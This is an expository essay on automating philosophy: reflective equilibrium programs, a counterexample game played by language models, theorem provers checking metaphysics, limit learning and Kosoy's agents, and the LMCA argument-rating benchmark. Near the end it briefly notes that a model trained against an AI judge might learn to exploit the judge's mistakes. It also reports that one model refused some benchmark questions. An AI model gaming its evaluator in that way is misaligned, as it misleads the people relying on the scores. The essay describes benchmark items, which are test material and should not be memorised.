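Rerunning the program also takes much more computation as sentences are added, because each new sentence triples the number of positions a thinker can take. The full reconstruction of Thomson's article has 25 sentences, so the program would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments each time it revised them. Freivogel and Cacean tried a version that needs less computation because it changes only one sentence per step. With the original scoring, only a third of its endpoints were global optima, and the share fell as the list of sentences grew.

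Language models may offer a way around the list of arguments. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, criticize the existing models of reflective equilibrium because they use highly simplistic sets of beliefs and usually don't involve any learning. In their own approach, a language model answers many questions, and the coherence of the answers is how probable it finds them as a whole:

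coherence = log *P*(*a*₁) + log *P*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log *P*(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

Here *a*₁ is the answer to the first question, and so on. The procedure picks a question, draws a new answer to it given the other current answers, and repeats. Over time this favors sets of answers that make one another likely.

Nobody has to write down the arguments, because the language model learned from its training text which claims tend to go together. But the reasons behind its probabilities are hidden among billions of numbers, whereas anyone can see why the 2021 program dropped *Switch*. The accuracy guarantee that Qiu and colleagues prove is also strongest when the language model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the correct answers. People disagree about the correct answers to questions about sacrificing one person to save five, so they can't check whether this condition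 holds for those questions.

### The Counterexample Game

Language models can also propose new cases, which the 2021 program can't do. Philosophy students sometimes play out exchanges like Anna and Ben's as a game. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it with 20 concepts, half of them nouns such as "friend" and "weed" and half verbs such as "to lie" and "to forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each. One copy of a model then described a case that the definition got wrong, another copy revised the definition, and so on.

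They ran the game in two ways. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for 10 rounds, six times per concept, for a total of 1,200 rounds. In the other, three older or cheaper models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds, also six times per concept, for a total of 6,000. The players could see all the earlier rounds in half of the games and only the current definition in the other half. They instructed the models not to switch to another concept, make the definition trivial, or merely list exceptions.

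Five people with philosophical training, including the two researchers, then judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples from the early rounds. One definition was that a game is an activity done for fun. Opus's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game, and all five accepted it. But on average they accepted 32% of the 60, while Opus accepted 60% when it acted as a judge. Opus accepted the counterexample in 96 of the 108 cases where it disagreed with a person.

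Some of this difference is a matter of strictness, so Drucker and Mahowald also measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Opus scored between 0.23 and 0.46 with the individual judges, and the judges scored between 0.10 and 0.38 with one another. Opus therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves, which wasn't very well. For example, the judges disagreed about whether a mother telling her child "You left the milk out again" is a counterexample to a definition of "accuse". Three accepted it, one thought the definition already covered it, and one found the definition ambiguous.

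The long games went badly. Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus also graded the definitions for accuracy, and its grades rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Opus did better when it played alone, but its share of valid counterexamples also fell, from 69% in the first round to between 17% and 30% in the second half of the game.

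Improving definitions probably explain part of the early drop in valid counterexamples, since a perfect definition has none. They don't explain the later drop, because accuracy stayed flat while validity kept falling. The definitions seem to have still had flaws that the attackers could no longer find.

Drucker and Mahowald suggest several reasons why the definitions got longer without getting better. The players kept repairing definitions in response to invalid counterexamples. When a counterexample was valid, they often added another exception instead of finding the idea that would have covered it, as defenders of the mathematical conjecture about corners, edges and faces did when they excluded picture frames. The models may also treat length as a sign of quality.

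Some definitions went back and forth. About four times per game, the players added and then removed a requirement that an expert understand principles and not merely know facts. Seeing the earlier rounds didn't help, since Opus's counterexamples were valid 35% of the time with the history and 36% without it. This suggests that the players didn't just forget what they had tried, but had trouble learning from it. In Dai's three-part model, they proposed and evaluated, but the record of past arguments hardly changed how well they did either.

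Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the game under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether philosophers would do better in 50 quick rounds. Philosophers have improved their definitions over decades, with time to think and many colleagues. Stronger models have appeared since Opus 4.5, and they may keep finding real flaws for longer.

### Proofs about God and abstract objects

Computers are much better at finding flaws in arguments when the rules are exact. Around 1970 Gödel shared a short argument for the existence of God. It relies on "positive" properties, which he didn't define but described with axioms. For example, if a property is positive, its negation is not, and any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive. It follows that, for any positive property, something could have it. Gödel defined a God-like being as one that has every positive property.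 He also assumed that necessary existence is positive, so a God-like being must have it, and after a few more steps he concluded that such a being necessarily exists.

In 2013 the logicians Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated Gödel's ontological argument into a language that automated theorem provers can use. These programs search for a proof of a given statement from given axioms. They confirmed that the conclusion follows in a version by the logician Dana Scott, and that Scott's axioms are consistent. But one prover, LEO-II, derived a contradiction from the axioms in Gödel's own notes, which apparently nobody had noticed even though philosophers had discussed the argument for decades.

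The reason was simple, but the prover's output was so hard to read that Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo took a long time to work it out. Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily implies all of the thing's properties, but he forgot to add that the thing must have the essence itself. Nothing could have the property of not being identical to itself, so nothing could have that property and lack some other one. In the logician's sense, it therefore implies every property, which makes it an essence of everything.

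Gödel also said that a thing exists necessarily if each of its essences must belong to something. Every thing now has an essence that nothing could have, so nothing could exist necessarily. This contradicts the claim that necessary existence is positive, which implies that something could have it. Scott's version avoids the contradiction because he had included the missing condition.

Provers later found a problem in a much larger theory, the philosopher Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects. A commenter under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* recommends Zalta's work to anyone who wants to formalize philosophy. Abstract objects include numbers and fictional characters. Sherlock Holmes isn't a detective in the way a living person can be, but being a detective is part of what defines him. Zalta says that Holmes "encodes" this property without having it. According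 to the theory, for any collection of properties there is an abstract object that encodes exactly those.

This could easily lead to a paradox. Let *K* be the property of encoding some property that one lacks, and consider the abstract object that encodes only *K*. If it has *K*, it must encode a property that it lacks, and since it encodes only *K*, it lacks *K*. If it lacks *K*, it encodes a property that it lacks, so it has *K*. Zalta knew about this and had rules against defining properties like *K* in terms of encoding.

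Daniel Kirchner, working with Benzmüller and Zalta, put the theory into a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, and found that the paradox could return. The rules didn't cover conditions inside descriptions, so someone could hide the forbidden condition in a phrase such as "the thing that is identical to *x* and encodes a property it lacks", then use that phrase to build a property the rules allowed. Zalta revised the theory in response.

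Anyone who understands these two contradictions can check them in a few minutes, without a vote on whether they are valid. In the Counterexample Game, however, trained judges often disagreed about a single case. Computer checking gives philosophers the kind of feedback Leahy thought they lacked, at least on whether their premises are consistent and their conclusions follow.

It doesn't help them choose the premises. The provers use only the logical form of a sentence, so they would have treated Gödel's axioms the same way if he had written "purple" instead of "positive". They also confirmed an older result that Scott's axioms imply that every truth is necessary, so nothing could have happened differently. Most people would take this as a reason to reject at least one of the axioms. But someone who is certain of the axioms could accept the consequence instead, and a philosopher who wants to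 avoid it still has to decide which axiom to change. Reflective equilibrium is meant to guide choices like these.

### Did anything come out that nobody put in?

The reflective equilibrium program passes, but only for its results about the method. Its designers didn't know in advance how often thinkers would agree, and nobody had written into the program the result that following the method can make compatible views incompatible. It fails on the trolley problem because *Principle* had to be on the list before the program could adopt it. The results about the method apply to a simplified version of it with a handful of sentences, and nobody has shown that people who use reflective equilibrium behave the same way.

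The Counterexample Game succeeds at producing single counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald didn't supply the example of the unhappy poker player, and five trained judges agreed that it worked, though the text Opus learned from may have contained a similar one. The program fails at improving definitions over many rounds. Even if it succeeded, it wouldn't explain conceptual analysis, because the step of thinking of a good counterexample takes place inside a language model.

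Computer-checked metaphysics is the clearest example of a philosophical method turned into a working program, because it exposed contradictions that Gödel and Zalta had missed in their own theories. But these programs use deduction, which logicians had made exact before anyone built an electronic computer.

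## What could be proved about an inquiry that never announces it has finished?

A program that checks proofs stops and reports a verdict, but philosophers rarely reach a final one, because a new argument can reopen almost any question. A guarantee about philosophical inquiry would therefore have to cover a process that may never end. Mathematicians have proved theorems about such processes since the 1960s, but only for computers.

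### A machine that may change its answer

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a "General Turing Machine", which can edit its earlier output and never has to stop running. The simpler machines he compares it with can't erase anything they have printed. A General Turing Machine computes an answer if its output eventually becomes that answer and never changes again.

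Dai wrote in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that this seems a lot like philosophy, where people keep changing their minds or adjusting their confidence as new arguments arrive, and never really know when they have reached a correct answer. He also asked what people should do if such a machine were their only way to solve very important problems and they couldn't copy it. He thought they would want to put "layers and layers of protection around it", which for philosophy might mean halting technological progress.

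A procedure converges in the limit if it settles on the right answer after finitely many changes of mind, even though nobody may ever know that it has settled. The standard example is the halting problem. No program that always finishes can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But a General Turing Machine can settle on the right answer for every program:

1. Print "doesn't stop".
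2. Run the program in question.
3. If it stops, change the answer to "stops" and leave it there.

If the program stops, it does so after a finite number of steps, and the machine's answer is right from then on. If the program never stops, the machine's answer is right from the start. Either way, the machine reaches the right answer after at most one change.

The trouble is that nobody can tell from the output whether that change is still to come. Suppose one program searches for positive whole numbers that would refute Fermat's Last Theorem, and another searches for four fifth powers that add up to a fifth power. The machine prints "doesn't stop" for both. It is right about the first, because the theorem is true. It is wrong about the second until the search reaches

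27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵,

which two mathematicians found by computer in 1966. Until then the two answers would have looked equally good. Running the first search for longer would never have made anyone certain either. Mathematicians became certain only through Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s, which didn't come from running the search.

### How many changes of mind?

Two papers on such procedures appeared in the same journal issue. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, called a problem "solved in the limit" if a procedure keeps guessing forever but, from some point on, always gives the same correct answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked which questions a machine could answer if it could revise its output any finite number of times.

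Putnam's answer was that a machine that can revise its answers can eventually settle exactly the questions an ordinary computer could decide if it could look up whether any given program stops, as one of Dai's alien boxes would allow. Unlike the revising machine, a computer with the box would also signal when its answer was final.

Putnam also described the questions that a machine can settle with at most *k* changes of mind, for some fixed *k*. These are the combinations, using "and", "or" and "not", of finitely many questions about whether a search ever succeeds. The table ranks some examples by how many changes they need in the worst case.

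| Question | Changes of mind |
|---|---|
| Does this program stop within a million steps? | None |
| Does this program ever stop? | 1 |
| Does exactly one of these two programs stop? | 2 |
| Is the number of programs on this list that stop even? | Finitely many, but more for longer lists |
| Does this program stop for every possible input? | No procedure settles on the right answer for every program |

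When the question is whether an even number of the programs on a list will eventually stop, the machine starts with "yes", because none has stopped yet and zero is even. It switches its answer each time another program stops, so a list of ten programs may require ten changes.

A weaker type of procedure can still answer questions like the last one. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) proved in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* that taking limits of limits, a finite number of times, can produce any function definable in the language of arithmetic. But the machine then reaches each guess only in the limit, so an observer could not be sure even what the current guess is.

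Kevin Kelly and other philosophers of science have applied these ideas to scientific method, with observations in place of a program's steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. It also applies the theory to Goodman's puzzle about grue emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or those examined before some date are green and the rest are blue, and that the switch could come in any year. A scientist who predicts green until a blue emerald turns up will change their mind at most once. Another scientist starts by predicting a switch to blue in 2030. If emeralds are still green then, this scientist must eventually change to "always green", and a blue emerald in 2040 could force a second change.

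Anyone who wants to reach the right answer with the fewest changes should therefore predict green. Unlike Carnap's logic of induction, this argument works equally well in a language that starts with "grue" and "bleen". But it depends on which sequences of emeralds are possible, and in some other versions of the puzzle the same standard favors "grue".

Such assumptions can determine whether a question has a solution at all. The philosopher Clark Glymour asked whether psychologists could discover how the mind is divided into modules by comparing the responses of healthy and brain-damaged people. He argued that no amount of this evidence could distinguish between some of the possible arrangements. Jeffrey Bub showed that a reliable method exists if psychologists can make certain restrictive assumptions about how the modules are connected.

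### Exceptions and objections

A partial result for philosophy could take the same form. Suppose philosophers want to know how many types of exception there are to the rule that people should keep their promises. Suppose also that each type eventually occurs to someone, and that everyone recognizes an exception when they see one.

- If there are at most three types, philosophers can settle the question with at most three changes of mind, by always answering with the number found so far. No method can guarantee fewer. A critic could hold back the first exception until they say "none", the second until they say "one", and the third until they say "two".
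- If the number is finite but could be anything, the same method still reaches the right answer, but there is no limit on how many changes it may need.
- If the exceptions might go on forever, no method is sure to work. A critic could produce exceptions until the philosophers say "they never end", then produce none until they name a number, then start again. The philosophers would either change their minds forever or stick to a wrong answer.

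This may be relevant to the Counterexample Game, in which language models kept adding clauses to their definitions. Players who repair a definition one exception at a time can finish only if the exceptions run out, and nobody has shown that they do for a concept like friendship.

Philosophers also explain exceptions away, so a more realistic model should include replies. Suppose that a claim is right if every objection to it has a good reply, and that nobody can overturn a good reply. A cautious philosopher accepts the claim at first, drops it whenever an objection is unanswered, and accepts it again once all the objections so far have replies. Each objection causes at most two changes of mind, so if there are five possible objections, the philosopher settles after at most ten changes.

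If the number of objections is unlimited, the philosopher may waver forever over a correct claim, because each new objection takes time to answer. No other method works for every debate of this type. If one did, it would also settle the last question in the table, with each possible input treated as an objection and the program's stopping on that input as the reply.

The problem becomes even harder if people can overturn replies. A commenter under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as a debate in which any step in an argument may face an objection nobody had thought of, other arguments may undermine that objection, and each round adds another level. In the model, questions that take more rounds require more nested limits. If no fixed number of rounds can settle every philosophical question, as Dai suspects, then no fixed number of limits would be enough either.

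It would help to know in advance which debates will settle, but Schmidhuber adapted Turing's argument about stopping to prove that no machine can determine this for all machines, even if it can revise its answer. If one could, someone could build a second machine that did the opposite of the first one's verdict on it. The second machine would keep switching its output between 0 and 1 while the verdict was "settles" and leave it unchanged while the verdict was "doesn't settle". This rules out a general test, but people can still prove that a particular type of debate settles, as the one with five objections does.

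### Missing answers and evidence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, learning theory applies whenever someone has a question, some candidate answers, and evidence for deciding among them. The answers must exclude one another and cover every possibility the inquirer's assumptions allow.

Philosophers often can't provide such a list, because the right answer may be one that nobody has thought of yet. They could complete the list by adding "none of the above", but settling on that answer would not achieve much. Sometimes the best response is to replace the question, as one commenter did by suggesting that one-boxers and two-boxers are answering different questions.

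Evidence is a bigger problem because a philosopher's theory can change what they think about a case, unlike a gemologist's theory, which doesn't change the color of an emerald. People also hesitate over some cases, such as the driver who sees the one real barn, and disagree about others. The example about promises avoided these problems by assuming that everyone recognizes an exception. Without that assumption, a theorem might still show that some method finds the principle that best fits a person's reactions. Philosophers would then need a separate argument that the reactions are a guide to the truth, or that fitting them is all philosophy can do. Carlsmith's idea of human-like philosophy would make the second claim easier to accept.

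These gaps also weaken Dai's comparison. A General Turing Machine solves a problem only if it eventually stops editing its output and leaves the correct answer, and some never stop. For the halting problem, a short proof shows that the machine ends up correct. Nobody has a comparable proof for philosophy, so the comparison describes how philosophy could succeed but gives no reason to think that it does.

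Even a proof that a method converges in the limit would leave open what it does before then. Critics have long complained that it could do anything in the short run. It could predict for a thousand years that the next emerald will be blue and still converge, as long as it eventually stopped. Learning theorists answer by adding goals. If a method must also guarantee the fewest possible changes of mind, any answer it gives must be the simplest one that fits the evidence, in a sense of "simplest" that doesn't depend on language. Learning theorists also study methods that avoid abandoning a true answer for a false one, which would be useful in philosophy.

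But the number of times a system changes its mind is a poor measure of harm. If the AI that Dai fears changed its mind only once, after wasting most of the future's value, the theorem would still hold but would be of no use. People who rely on such a system would want a limit on the damage it can do before it settles.

### Kosoy's agents

Kosoy instead proposes starting with a theory of agents (systems that learn about their surroundings and pursue goals) and modeling philosophical reasoning within it. In the discussion under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, she gives the example of an agent that formalizes some of its intuitive knowledge, such as what it values. She regards this as translating from an internal language that nobody else can read into one that others can observe.

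This could supply some of the missing evidence. Anna can usually tell whether someone knows something, although she struggles to define knowledge. If her definition is a translation of those judgments, it is correct when it sorts cases the way she already does, and a theorem could establish how many cases she must consider before it stops changing. This approach would suit conceptual analysis, but it would help less in deciding whether she ought to value what she does, since her values could be bad even if the translation were perfect.

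An agent that studies its own thinking also violates the assumption in most learning theorems that the truth is one of the hypotheses the agent considers. Kosoy explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself. For example, if it could read an exact prediction of its next choice, it could do the opposite.

Kosoy and her collaborators developed infra-Bayesianism for situations like this, as she said on the same podcast a year later (AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022). A hypothesis can describe part of the world, for example that every second symbol in a sequence is a 1, and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case among the possibilities the hypothesis allows. It can therefore learn a true partial law even when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Someone still has to specify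 the set of partial hypotheses in advance, so the theory loosens the requirement for a fixed list of answers but doesn't remove it.

Kosoy has proved guarantees for such agents in "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines without knowing how well each one pays. Her theorems limit the agent's regret, which is how much less it earns than it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. For certain sets of hypotheses, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. In these problems the agent receives a payoff after every choice, but a philosopher who gives the wrong answer about free will may never find out.

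Kosoy's work also faces the problem of irreversible mistakes, which learning theorists call traps. An agent can't learn by trial and error that a button destroys it. Kosoy concluded that, because of traps, agents can't in general learn hypotheses about the physical universe. They can learn facts about computable mathematics if they have enough computing power and the computations have no side effects. Philosophy would be equally safe to learn by trial and error if philosophical mistakes had no effects outside the discussion, but Dai is concerned with systems that act on their conclusions.

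The parts of the program closest to philosophy were still at an early stage in 2023. She still only hoped to prove theorems about which kinds of agents learning systems become. In a talk that year she presented a formal model of an agent that improves its own thinking, but her 2024 *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* don't cover such agents. The program does have a real advantage over metaphilosophy. Her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), sets out the main problems and ways to attack them, and according to a later comment under it, the program has more problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them.

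In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Jessica Taylor and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a guarantee about a reasoner that never finishes. Their procedure, logical induction, gives every mathematical statement a probability and keeps revising it. We can think of the probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if someone proves the statement. The procedure sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits. As a result, every probability settles down, approaching 1 if the statement is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The probabilities can also become sensible long before a proof arrives. For example, the procedure should learn to give about a 10% probability to a distant digit of π being 7, if no fast method predicts such digits better. But the procedure relies on a steady supply of proofs to expose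 bad prices. If a statement has neither a proof nor a refutation, its probability settles somewhere between 0 and 1, and another version of the procedure may settle on a different number. Most philosophical questions have neither, unless someone translates them into mathematics and convinces others that the translation is faithful.

So nobody has reached the guarantee milestone for philosophical questions, and a negative theorem may come before a positive one. A positive theorem depends on its assumptions, and the assumptions that everyone recognizes an exception and that good replies are final are probably false. Assumptions that make an inquiry too easy don't weaken a proof that it can't be guaranteed to settle. For instance, no method settles every debate with unlimited objections even when all good replies are final, so no method can when people may overturn some replies.

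## Can philosophical work be scored when nobody knows the answer?

Many guarantees about inquiry would depend on people recognizing good objections. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has been testing how well people and AI models do this. In August 2026 the team, working with Anthropic, combined three tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The main test compares models' ratings of arguments with those of human experts, so nobody has to know which side of the debate is right.

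### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, give free will as an example of a conceptual question, because people can make progress on it by debating arguments even though it has no accessible answer or agreed method. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, for example, people can prove that some properties of a voting rule are incompatible, but they can only argue about which properties a rule should have.

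The team's central idea is that people can judge arguments about such questions more easily, and with less dispute, than the answers themselves. Suppose someone proposes utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone's well-being. One critic objects that most people wouldn't push a man off a bridge even to save five others. Another objects that utilitarians have trouble comparing outcomes with infinite well-being. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are sensible, that the first is more central to the theory, and that the second is harder to rebut. They can also agree that the second hardly matters if the utilitarian was only talking about finite cases. This is why the team thinks an argument is easier to rate when raters know what it responds to.

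Cooper and colleagues find the idea hard to justify in theory, but they offer some evidence for it. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. The team also assumes that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions, but the evidence for this is weaker. People usually decide philosophical questions by considering arguments, but they may be deciding them wrongly.

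### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that nobody can derive a claim about what people ought to do from purely factual premises. One text in the dataset tries to do it anyway:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One objection is that an "ought" is hidden in premise 2. The argument works only if premise 2 implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. A weaker objection is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, just as a report that she believed the Earth was flat would be about her and not about the shape of the Earth.

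Three raters scored both objections from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | What the raters ask | Objection to premise 1 | Objection to premise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far does the objection refute those claims? | 0 to 0.1 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the objection is true? | 0 to 0.2 | 1 |
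| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out exactly what it means? | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing? | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one problem? | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? | 0 to 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell for the tempting objection and rated it 0.9 overall.

Centrality times strength estimates how much an objection should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. Suppose a position gives *X* and *Y* a 50% chance each, independently, and says that *Z* is true if either of them is. *Z* then has a 75% chance. A critic who completely refutes *X* lowers that to 50%, a cut of one third, so the objection has a strength of 1 and a centrality of about 1/3. Raters often can't tell which of the two scores should be low. If a critic complains that a voting system violates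 some unimportant rule, raters could call the complaint central but weak, or strong but peripheral. The product is low either way, so the team compares only the products.

Keeping conclusions out of the ratings is harder than the method makes it seem. A defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 is a claim about the truth of some beliefs, and that if Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs make it a moral claim, any beliefs she has about horse racing should also make it a claim about horse racing. The raters gave the objection to premise 2 full marks for centrality and strength, and in doing so decided that no such reply works and that the argument fails. Cooper and colleagues accept that raters sometimes have to take sides, for example when a position depends on one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and the objection simply rejects one-boxing.

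### What goes into the index

The team calls its collection of rated arguments LMCA, short for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. By August 2026 it contained 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. The texts cover subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Their sources include books, blogs, student coursework and language models.

Epoch AI explains that a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. A correlation doesn't penalize a model whose ratings are all too high, as long as it separates good arguments from bad ones. A simpler measure, average squared error, can be misleading. In 2025, only a few leading models had a smaller error than a program that would give every argument the same score of a bit over 0.3.

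The second test, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), checks whether a model's answers fit together. For example, *A* must be at least as probable as *A* and *B* together. If a model gives a 30% probability that bees feel pain, and another copy of it gives 40% that bees both feel pain and have pain that matters morally, the model fails. Language models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the team checked and approved.

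Consistency is a reasonable requirement, since a model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, but a consistent model can still be wrong. A model that answered 50% to everything would pass the test about bees, though other types of constraint could rule it out. A person who follows one terrible moral principle everywhere can also be consistent.

DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, most of them by Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on the subject. They concern situations in which someone predicts an agent's choice, as in Newcomb's problem, or the agent deals with copies of itself. Unlike conceptual questions, these have right answers. For example, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000 under evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about what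 the predictor did. Two-boxers can agree with this arithmetic and still take both boxes. According to Epoch AI, another 130 questions ask about attitudes, including whether to take one box, but they don't count toward the score. A two-boxer could therefore get full marks on DTBench, although Dai thinks two-boxers are bad at this type of philosophy.

LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the other two tests 20% each. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. Because the human ratings are noisy, the team estimates that even the best possible judge would get only about 85 on LMCA. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about

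0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, give or take about 2 points. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the LMCA ceiling in about a year. DTBench was already close to its ceiling, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly.

Fable 5 was Anthropic's strongest model on many other benchmarks at the time, but it scored lower on the index than Opus 5. The Meta and Google models that led their companies' results on other benchmarks also didn't lead them on the index. So the index may measure something besides general ability. In the 2025 tests, by contrast, the ranking of models on LMCA had mostly followed their general ability. Fable 5 refused to answer some questions, and the team used Opus 5's answers instead. That probably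 isn't why Fable 5 scored lower, since Opus 5 did better, but it obscures how well Fable 5 would do alone.

Anthropic published a newer LMCA result in September 2026, from tests that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran on Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The model generally did better than public models across METR's tests but was still below expert level on LMCA, which METR counted among the tests that required the most judgment.

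### Do the raters agree?

Emery Cooper, a researcher on the team, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. She gave about two thirds of the ratings and is the only rater for more than half of the arguments. A high score on LMCA therefore mostly reflects agreement with her.

The 2025 paper compares her first ratings with those of three colleagues and with those of OpenAI's GPT-5, then the best model. The measure is a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings, where the overall rating gets half the weight and 0 means a perfect match.

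| Colleague | Arguments in common | Colleague's difference from Emery Cooper | GPT-5's difference on the same arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three colleagues were closer to her than GPT-5 was, though not by a large margin.

The team also ran a more careful test with 52 arguments. Four people rated all of them, and two others rated some. They first rated the arguments without seeing one another's scores, then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were not supposed to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Individual raters differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5 differed by 0.169.

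These numbers make the people look somewhat better than they were, because each person's rating is part of the average it is compared with. If one of four raters gives an argument 0.08 more than the average of the other three, that rater is only 0.06 above the average of all four. GPT-5 didn't have this advantage, because its ratings weren't part of the average. The comparisons in the table don't have this problem.

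Some of the agreement came before the raters talked, so it probably wasn't all due to long discussions wearing people down. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing the others' scores, and her difference from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the ratings of the best AI judges while doing this, but they seemed to help little compared with simply checking her work. This suggests that, at least for her, part of the initial disagreement came from haste or oversight rather than a different view of philosophy.

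Most of the large disagreements were about what a text meant or how much detail an objection needed. After the discussion, nearly all of them had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether an objection's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the objection was. The team's central idea predicts this, but a single case is weak evidence.

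Three large disagreements remained, and one of them came from differing intuitions. The position in one text is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The objection is that it seems strange to call someone born without legs free to walk, but not someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Three raters found this fairly convincing and gave it between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, but Emery Cooper gave it 0.35. If this had been one of the many arguments that only she rated, the dataset would have recorded it as a weak objection.

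In another case, the raters disagreed about how much the position already took into account. The text proposes that the state move households, if necessary, so that every district matches the country's ethnic proportions. The objection is that people have a right to choose where they live. One rater gave the objection 0.70. Another gave it only 0.13, since anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it overrides people's choices.

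These results are better than those from the Counterexample Game, where trained judges often disagreed, perhaps because the LMCA raters had detailed instructions and more time. But the LMCA raters also had more in common. The four who rated all 52 arguments work together at Redwood Research and built the index. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. A simple test would be to give the same arguments and instructions to, for example, a Catholic moral philosopher, a Marxist political theorist and a philosopher trained in India's classical tradition.

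### Clues in the writing

Even if the ratings are right, a model may predict them for the wrong reasons. Cooper and colleagues warn that arguments written by models are disproportionately weak, and that the long ones written by the researchers are nearly always strong. They suspect a judge could do well by picking up on such differences without following the reasoning.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. In 2025, models had written 478 of the 951 arguments then in the dataset. Suppose these had an average rating of 0.2, the others had an average of 0.5, and the standard deviation of all the ratings was 0.3. If a judge correctly guessed who wrote each argument and gave it only the average rating for its group, its ratings would have a correlation of 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 with the experts', an LMCA score of 50. The averages and standard deviation are invented, but the team could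 do the same calculation with the real ones.

The raters may have responded to style too. The team didn't tell them who or what had written each argument, but they could often tell when it was a language model. They also noticed that a model's argument sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident, because the text that followed showed a misunderstanding of it. A rater who expects this may read a vague sentence less generously when it sounds like a model wrote it. To separate style from quality, someone could rewrite every argument in the same plain style, have new raters check that the meaning hadn't changed, and see how far the models' scores fell.

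LMCA's raters gave similar scores, but the measure milestone requires judges with different training, and nobody has shown that such judges would agree. LMCA is still the closest anyone has come to meeting the milestone, and choosing raters with different training might be enough to meet it.

### Has anyone's philosophy improved?

So far, people have mainly used LMCA to evaluate models, as METR did with Mythos 5.1. That is a real use, but the use milestone requires someone to do better philosophy because of LMCA.

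LMCA could also help improve arguments. Suppose the dataset contains three rated objections to a position. One model can write a fourth, and another can rate it after reading the instructions and the three examples. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate. A company could then train the first model to write objections that the second rates highly. But this is close to the plan Dai criticized in 2019, because the first model might learn to exploit the second one's mistakes. If the second model wrongly gave the objection to Aunt Dahlia's first premise a high rating, the training would encourage more objections like it.

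A fair test would give philosophers equal time to revise drafts of their papers, half with objections from a model trained on LMCA and half with objections from an ordinary model. Readers who had never seen the LMCA instructions would then compare the revised papers. No such comparison seems to have been published, so the use milestone remains unmet.

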